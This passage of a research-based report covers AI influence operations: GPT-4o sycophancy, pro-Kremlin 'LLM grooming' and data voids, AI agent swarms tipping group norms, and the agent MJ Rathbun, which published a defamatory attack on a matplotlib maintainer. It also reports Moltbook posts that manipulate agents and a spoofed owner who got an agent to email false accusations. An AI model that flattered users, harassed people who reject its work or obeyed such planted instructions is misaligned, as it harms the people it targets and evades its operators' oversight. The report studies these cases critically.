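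OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI mistakenly treated the result as evidence that the model was good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

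OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could react quickly partly because the flattery was easy to see. The behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have been much harder to spot. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a model that misled only 2% of them would have affected 10 million people while behaving normally with everyone else.

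### How planted articles reach a chatbot

Audience reactions and published text both shape a model. The published text can reach a chatbot's answers by two routes.

The slower route is training. Models pick up facts, phrases and attitudes from the enormous amounts of web text that developers collect to train them. An article published today might affect a model released months later, and the developer can't easily remove the article's influence.

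The faster route is live search. Many chatbots search the web when asked a question and base their answers on some of the results. A false article can affect an answer as soon as the search engine finds it, but only while the chatbot still retrieves it.

The best evidence for the training route concerns ordinary state media, which governments produce for people to read. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public collection of training text for passages that matched material written or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents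 came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

The researchers then gave an open-weight model extra training on news that the state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese state media and ordinary Chinese web text had smaller effects. The companies behind commercial models don't disclose their training data, so the evidence about those models is less direct. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, these models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern.

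Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional. A government that controls a national press for decades produces a huge amount of text, and the study's results don't show that a few hundred websites built to influence AI systems could have the same effect.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant content for AI models to learn from, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". The network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, republishes Russian propaganda in large quantities. Schroeder and colleagues point out that its sites duplicate each other's articles, are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They conclude that the sites are probably aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models.

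Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than swaying people directly. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the tactic was working. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

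Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged that result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

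Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 were to NewsGuard's own very specific questions. The other 20 were to questions that the researchers had matched to details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None were to questions about false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

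Their study was small, used only English and took place on a single day. But they made a testable prediction that chatbots would do well on general questions about the war and badly on obscure claims.

### What the 2026 audits found

The largest test so far supports the first half of that prediction. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

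In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids. It chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Many of those answers included a warning or a rebuttal, and the share that presented the claim as true was about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

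These and other audits look contradictory until one compares what they asked and what they counted.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some very specific | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian propaganda organisation | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
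| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% to 34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

The Demos result comes from InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* ("Study: AI reproduces Russian fakes", 2026). Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 AI answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenaries. Just over half of the answers rebutted the claims. Another 31% used the foundation's narratives without naming the source, which could mislead readers even if the answers didn't endorse those narratives.

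Two further tests covered false news from more than one source. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January. By contrast, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia in a 30-question test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The first test used 10 claims and the second used 30 questions, so the choice of a few difficult stories could account for much of the difference in results.

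### Grooming or a gap in the news?

Data voids explain the pattern better than general contamination of the models does. If the Pravda network had changed what models learned about the war, its claims should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions, but in the largest test they rarely did.

The timing of some false claims also suggests that AI systems found them through live search rather than training. In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI hadn't happened. When GDI asked about it in August, one of Mistral's answers stated the capture as fact. Claude's answer attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media. The claim was only a few weeks old, so it is unlikely to have gone through a full cycle of training and release.

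But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, and Alyukov and colleagues contrast the two too sharply. Reliable newspapers rarely report that a village hasn't fallen, so anyone who invents its capture also creates a data void, because nobody else has covered the topic. A propagandist planting stories for chatbots would therefore succeed on obscure claims and fail on famous ones, which is the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found. Their evidence counts against a broad effect on the models, but it can't show what the network's operators intended.

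Some gaps have more ordinary causes. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that many leading newspapers charge for access or block the software that AI companies use to collect text, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey remain free. When a newspaper blocks AI companies to protect its income, their systems may learn about a subject from outlets that want their text copied instead.

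Blocking known propaganda sites mostly keeps them out of an AI system's search results, but may not stop it from agreeing with their false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results included one of them fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, though the test was too small to detect a modest change. False stories also spread to other sites. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

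How much harm this does depends on how often people ask about such claims, which the audits can't measure because researchers wrote the questions or generated them automatically. Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users will seldom ask anything specific enough to turn up a Pravda story. That may be true of people who are curious about the war, but someone who has just seen a rumour online may well ask a chatbot whether it is true, and will probably include the names and details that make the search return pages from the people who invented it.

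## Can groups of AI agents change a community's norms?

People learn norms partly by watching each other, so an operator with many AI agents might be able to change a community's norms without persuading anyone by argument. Experiments support parts of this idea. A committed minority whose members never change their position can overturn a convention in a small group of people, and similarly committed AI agents can do the same in a group of other agents. There is much less evidence on groups that mix people and agents, and none of it shows agents overturning an established norm in a real community.

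### How a minority of people can tip a group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partner's choices, and they weren't rewarded for getting the whole group to agree. Every group still quickly settled on one name.

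The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

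The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game lay between them. Centola and colleagues explain the tipping point with a model in which people choose whichever name would have earned them the most with their recent partners. They estimated that participants based this choice on roughly their last 12 rounds.

A rough calculation shows how a quarter of the group can change the name the other three quarters use. If 25% of members always use the new name, a person's last 12 partners will include seven or more of them by chance about one time in 70, and that person will switch. If the minority is only 15%, this happens about one time in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common, and above the tipping point this happens fast enough to make others switch too. Below it, the few people who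 switch mostly meet people who use the old name, and they go back to it.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure isn't universal. In their model, people with shorter memories are easier to tip. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments in which researchers could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the group.

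### How AI agents settle on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with AI agents. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and they played a version of the same exercise, which researchers call the naming game:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
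2. Each agent reads the rules and a list of ten letters in random order. It also sees a record of its last five rounds, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it won or lost.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing what the other has picked.
4. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

The instructions didn't mention a group, so each agent was only trying to match one partner. At first the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and rarely matched. In a version with only two letters, an agent that succeeded in its first round repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed changed letters 97.3% of the time. Once a letter gained a small lead, agents met it more often and soon settled on it. With three of the four models, the agents reached a shared letter after about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached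 one.

Some models favoured certain letters from the start, so the winning letter wasn't random. When the list included A, the group always settled on A. But a group could also develop a preference that its members didn't have at the start. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose Q and M almost equally often in their first round. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. This difference built up over many rounds, and all 40 groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed it.

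The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The number of added agents needed to make a group switch depended on the model and on whether the group had started with the letter it tended to favour.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn the weaker letter | Needed to overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
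| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents gave up the weaker letter without any outside pressure. At the other extreme, 16 agents out of 24 are a majority. The models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a larger group, a shorter memory and only three runs per test. Even so, the range is far too wide for a single threshold to hold for all AI agents.

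Larger groups may behave differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues simulated much bigger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This may not be a convention in the usual sense, since a convention is normally one of several that a group could have adopted.

### Whether the models already knew the game

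The naming game is well known among researchers, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents' behaviour could therefore reflect that data rather than a new social process. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that memorisation alone can't easily explain why the strength and direction of the collective bias differ from model to model.

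In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game and four other classic experiments on 12 open-weight models. In the standard version, every agent saw the names in the same order, and groups agreed quickly because their members already leaned towards the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably.

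Agents seem to form conventions, the only finding that Bin Tareaf rated as robust. Other behaviour was fragile. In one model, cooperation changed by 58 percentage points when he swapped the order of two actions in the instructions. He concluded that AI societies currently support "exploratory claims and no more", which is a good reason not to treat the thresholds in the table as estimates for people.

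### Where the stubborn agents sit

In all these games any player could meet any other, but in most communities a few members talk to almost everybody and most talk to only a handful. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference in simulated groups of 10,000 agents that copied the choices of four language models.

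On the most uneven network the researchers tested, stubborn agents placed at random typically had to make up 16% of the population to change the norm. That share fell to 3% if they held the best-connected positions and rose to 35% if they held the least-connected ones. For most of the models, norms were also easier to change on a network than in a group where anyone could meet anyone, so experiments without a network may make groups look more stable than they are.

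Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could work from the edges of a social network, where political mobilisation often begins. In this simulation, starting at the edge took the most resources, though recruiting protesters may not work like replacing a word. Well-connected positions are also the hardest for an operator to get, because a new account starts with no followers, and several of the documented campaigns never gained many.

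### Agents that follow the majority

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 50 agents without this reward. The agents chose between two opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". At each turn, one agent saw a list of the opinions the other 49 supported, then chose which to support. The agents read no arguments and remembered nothing from earlier turns.

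Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described nearly all the choices:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent chooses opinion A, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. A's lead in the group, m, runs from −1 when everyone supports B to +1 when everyone supports A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

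Suppose that β is 2 and h, the leaning towards A, is 0.2. An agent will choose A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else supports B. An evenly split group will therefore move towards A, while a group that starts with nearly everyone on B will settle at about 94% support for B. If h were 0.5, enough agents would switch from B to A to bring the whole group to A.

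Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, could become trapped in a position against their usual leaning on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

Agents that joined a group temporarily could change its view even after they left. Gemma agents usually preferred to classify people by gender identity rather than biological sex. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that held the opposite view and wouldn't change it to a group of 50. The group adopted that view and kept it after the 35 left. But when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

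The researchers call this collective misalignment. They argue that agents that seem acceptable when tested one by one can settle, as a group, on a position they would reject alone. The experiment shows something slightly narrower, because it compared the group's choice with that of a group that started evenly split, not with that of a single agent on its own. Some of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, have no right answer, so "misaligned" only means that the group went against its own leaning. The agents' only information was a list of what others supported, which makes following the majority less surprising. The 35 agents added to the original 50 made up 41% of the enlarged group, though the researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some other cases.

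The result matters most where agents mainly interact with other agents, as on the agent-only network Moltbook. Developers who test each agent separately could miss problems that appear only in groups.

### A thousand voices with the information of ten

De Marzo and colleagues point out that their agents responded to the opinions they could see, regardless of the group's actual make-up. A minority that posts far more than everyone else can therefore look like a majority. A synthetic consensus would mislead people in a similar way if they assumed that each account belonged to a different, independent person. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to plant the same view in separate communities, so that people who normally disagree seem to support it.

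Trusting a crowd is often sensible. If 1,000 people estimate the cost of a new bridge, some will guess too high and others too low, and their errors will largely cancel out. This works much less well if they all rely on the same faulty report. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent judgements that would be as informative as n related ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

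Here r is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The formula comes from comparing the variances of averages. The average of n independent judgements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of judgements has correlation r, the variance rises to (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), the same as for a smaller number of independent judgements.

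If 1,000 voices have a correlation (r) of 0.1, their effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Even a million such voices would carry only about as much information as ten independent people, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10.

People in real crowds aren't fully independent either, since they read the same newspapers and talk to their friends. But someone who knows that ten colleagues got a story from the same newspaper can treat it as one report, while a swarm hides its common source. If one operator decides what 1,000 accounts will say, r is close to 1 and the accounts together provide about as much information as one voice. Even that may be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that each voice is an honest attempt to get the answer right.

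Suppose 100 people on a local forum discuss a plan for a new road, and 40 support it while 60 oppose it. An operator then adds 900 accounts that support the plan. Visible support rises from 40% to 94%, although no real person has changed their mind and readers have learned nothing new about the road.

It is uncertain how many people would go along with such a crowd. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on conformity to groups of robots. One found no significant effect, another found that people did conform, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. But the participants could see that the group consisted of machines, which an operator running a covert swarm would hide.

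### What the IO Factory simulations measure

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated entire influence campaigns, from planning to amplification. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the *Science* article about swarms.

The main simulations had 10,000 "civilians", AI agents with invented personalities and lists of accounts they followed. Another 1,000 agents acted as operators. Civilians had a score from 0 to 10 for each belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian saw a post, an AI judge could rate how relevant and persuasive it was, and a fixed rule then updated the civilian's score. The rule multiplied the post's persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in its author, the judge's confidence and several other factors. A post could count for less when a civilian saw it again.

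The researchers ran each simulation with the operators and again without them. They call the extra change in the campaign's intended direction "directional lift". For example, if average trust in public institutions fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with the operators and to 5.8 without them, a campaign to lower that trust would have a lift of 0.3. Over 13 pairs of runs, the actual lift was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for lowering trust in public institutions.

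A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle a simulation of that size. The lift figures don't include results from this run.

The researchers decided in advance that persuasive posts would change the civilians' scores, and by what rule, so these results aren't evidence about people. Doubling the rate in that rule would make each post about twice as effective. The differences were statistically significant, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them, but this doesn't show that the rule is correct. The operators also reached about half of the civilians, which real operators might never achieve.

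Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The simulator is more useful for studying how a campaign is organised, because defenders can follow a post from the operators' plan to the civilians who saw it, which they can rarely do on a real platform.

### People and agents in the same group

Testing whether any of this applies to people requires putting people and agents in the same group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of 24 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In each of 40 rounds, random partners saw the same abstract shape and each described it in one English sentence. They earned more if their sentences were similar. The human players, students recruited from Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI but not how many. The agents had no hidden message to promote.

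| AI agents in the group | People | Similarity of the final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | About 4% higher |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, but a moderate number made agreement harder. When agents were in the large majority, the group agreed again, but on a different kind of description. The shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, but was mostly words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 18. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so people gradually moved towards the agents' descriptions.

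People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, even though people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents. They may have conformed to the new norm without coming to like it. If so, hiding which accounts are AI would remove one reason people resist.

These results are suggestive, but judging by the participant numbers, the researchers appear to have run only one group for each mix. They calculated statistical significance from the individual members, who had been influencing each other for 40 rounds. As the formula for correlated judgements shows, 24 people who have learned to speak alike provide far less evidence than 24 strangers. Another group with eight agents might have reached high agreement. When the researchers ran such a group with a weaker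 AI model, agreement was slightly higher than in the all-human group.

The experiment also didn't test whether agents can overturn an existing convention, since they were present from the first round. The closest test was a further group in which eight agents, a third of the members, had instructions to stick to their own wording. That share was larger than the quarter that was enough in Centola and colleagues' game. These agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. A direct test would let people settle on a convention before adding AI agents with the same instructions, and would use many groups for each number of agents.

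Two other experiments with mixed groups address the question less directly. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one programmed agent spent ten rounds deciding how much to pay into a shared fund. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether the fourth member was labelled as AI. However, they saw only group-level results, so they couldn't tell what the agent itself had done.

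*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used a game about choosing a route, which isn't the same as following a norm. Agents and people reacted in opposite ways to the same warning, which is another reason not to use agents as stand-ins for people. The experiment also had a stronger design for studying mixed groups, with eight separate groups for each of three mixes of people and agents.

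### Why real communities may be different

The participants in Centola and colleagues' game had only just adopted their name for a face, and had no reason beyond the money to care about it. Members of a real community, such as a religious forum or a patients' group, may have kept a norm for years and believe that breaking it is wrong. Centola and colleagues accept that such commitment can make people more resistant to change. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, a minority could still overturn it, though it had to be slightly larger than before. But a model can't show how strong that bias is in a particular community.

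Estimates from outside the laboratory vary widely. Ashery and colleagues cite studies that put the tipping point at 30% to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, and others in which 0.3% of a population was enough to set off a change in language or behaviour.

Partners in the naming game were anonymous, so every choice counted equally. In a real community, reputation matters because people know who has given good advice and who joined last week. An agent that kept the same identity could earn a reputation, but its operator would then have more to lose if a moderator removed it.

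People also have ties outside the platform. Suppose agents make up 30% of the voices on a forum, but a member has half of their conversations about the subject with family and colleagues. Only 15% of the voices this person hears will be artificial, which would have been too few to change the norm in Centola and colleagues' game. Members can also leave the forum or remove the newcomers, which the participants in these experiments couldn't do.

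An operator's task could also be easier in real communities because, in most online groups, a few members write nearly everything and the rest only read. If a forum has 1,000 members but only 30 of them regularly post about a subject, ten agents who joined them would make up a quarter of the regular posters.

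## What harm can agents do when nobody ordered it?

The volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, have a norm that a person must stand behind every piece of new code and show that they understand it. In February 2026 one of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, turned down code from an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an attack on his character. Its operator later denied ordering the attack.

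### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Shambaugh told the story in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In the first, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, he explained that people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had adopted their rule because coding agents were helping people submit many poor contributions.

On 10 February, Shambaugh closed the agent's request to replace one function with another, a change that cut running time by 36% in the agent's own test. The maintainers had reserved the task for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken him.

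The agent described what it did next in a log, *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. One had saved only 25%, so the agent accused him of hypocrisy. It published what it called a "scathing blog post" and linked to it from the closed request. Its list of lessons learned included "Research is weaponizable".

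In the roughly 1,100-word post, the agent blamed the rejection on ego, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented some invented details as fact. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the comment the agent left for Shambaugh: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

Within three days the agent published an apology, but it left the attack online. It went on submitting code to other projects and didn't attack anyone else.

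The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later dropped the idea because the gain depended too much on the machine running the code. But about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is his impression of comments about himself, not a survey, but it suggests that people were more likely to side with the version they read first.

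### What the operator had set up

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

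The operator had told the agent to check for replies on a schedule, manage its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After people complained about the attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". They didn't explain why they kept the agent running for another six days.

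They also shared the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session to set an agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The file prohibited leaking private information and being "an asshole", and said everything else was "fair game".

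*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces OpenClaw's default file, which includes an instruction to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public". Rathbun's file has no such line. Either the operator or the agent could have removed it, since another line invited the agent to rewrite the file. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared.

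Nobody can tell whether the missing line would have prevented the attack. But Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It was just a plain description of a character for the agent to play, with none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

### Whose act was it?

The agent's public activity shows that software was running the account. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours after it started. But the operator could have sent a one-line order during those eight hours without leaving a public trace.

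Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order | 75% | It worked too fast for a person, later apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and took six days to come forward |
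| A person wrote the post and posed as an AI | 5% | This kind of attack had not happened before |

The third explanation doesn't fit well with the activity records. Choosing between the first two is harder, because the agent's speed and writing style show only that an AI wrote the post, not whether the operator asked for it. The main evidence that the operator didn't is the operator's denial and the lack of a clear motive. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents reported online, also favours misalignment over malicious prompting, but the operator's private messages to the agent would be much better evidence.

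If the operator is telling the truth, no person chose the target or the method, so the attack was in a limited sense the agent's own act. But a person had given the agent its goal, a blog and permission to reply without asking, and had at least left a combative personality file in place. In the terms used earlier for influence campaigns, the agent adapted within a plan.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since easy and untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. It does affect who should worry, though, because an order would be evidence of only one spiteful operator. If nobody ordered the harassment, other people could cause the same kind of harm by giving an agent a similar file and not paying attention.

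### Do agents police each other?

Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of its agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Some researchers asked whether the agents were developing their own norms.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents responded when others posted instructions that might be risky. Their sample contained 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They searched the posts for words and phrases that suggest an instruction, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 7,173 posts (18.4%). They also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else.

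Most comments fell into the last group. Warnings were a larger share of comments on posts with instruction words than on other posts, and insults were rare on both. Manik and Wang saw this as early evidence that agents can develop norms without human oversight.

Their method is too crude to show that. The list included "do" and "use", so the question "Do you use a calendar?" would count as a potentially risky instruction. A comment containing "unsafe" could count as a warning even if it agreed with a post about security. Manik and Wang call the difference in warnings significant, but they report no statistical test and give the rates only in a chart. They also couldn't tell whether any agent had followed an instruction.

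*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used an AI model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts and rated 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were labelled "manipulative", the category in which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Only 1.48% of all posts were openly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run dangerous commands. These posts appeared among ordinary technical discussions, where any agent might read them.

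*MoltNet* (2026) gives some further evidence that agents form norms. Most Moltbook communities had a recognisable style of post, and agents objected when others broke the pattern. But agents may write alike because they run on similar models or follow the same suggestions from the platform.

For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments over nearly five months. Individual agents became more repetitive over their first weeks, and weaker evidence suggested that they also became more like each other. These changes could look like a growing norm even if no agent had learned what its community expected.

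*NormGym* (2026) tested in the laboratory whether agents could work out the norms of an unfamiliar community. The agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others obey or break the rules, which is one of the main ways people learn norms. Extra training helped little.

### How much of Moltbook did people write?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of Moltbook's content that people wrote or prompted, but human involvement was extensive. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules. When Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. The survey covered only owners of agents whose writing stood out, so other owners may have intervened less.

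*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security flaw also let people post directly as any agent. The same breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Outsiders can influence agents too. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posing as an agent's owner got it to email false accusations about a person to its whole mailing list.

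Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours would score about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours would score 1.5, although both sets of gaps average four hours. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

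Of the 9,838 Moltbook agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. These are shares of agents, not posts, and the autonomous agents typically posted about twice as often. Shambaugh misreads this result when he writes that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity.

The figures are uncertain even as shares of agents, because a technical fault can also make posting irregular. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation included that outage and 30 normal gaps, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score above 1.3 and so count as human-influenced.

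Li treats the outage as a check on the method, since agents with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the site returned. Li says this happened because owners had to log their agents back in by hand. But Li also explains a high share of regular agents over the next three days by saying that they needed no such help and returned before the human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation.

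The evidence about particular events is more convincing. Li traced six themes that had spread widely, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four apparently coordinated accounts wrote almost a third of the comments in one part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. Those comments mostly reflect someone's script rather than the views of a community.

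Manik and Wang assumed that their data contained no human writing. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) takes a safer approach and treats its findings as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about independent agents. On that reading, Moltbook shows that people and agents together can fill a network with sermons, spam and warnings, but it reveals little about which norms agents would develop on their own.

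### Who answers for the harm?

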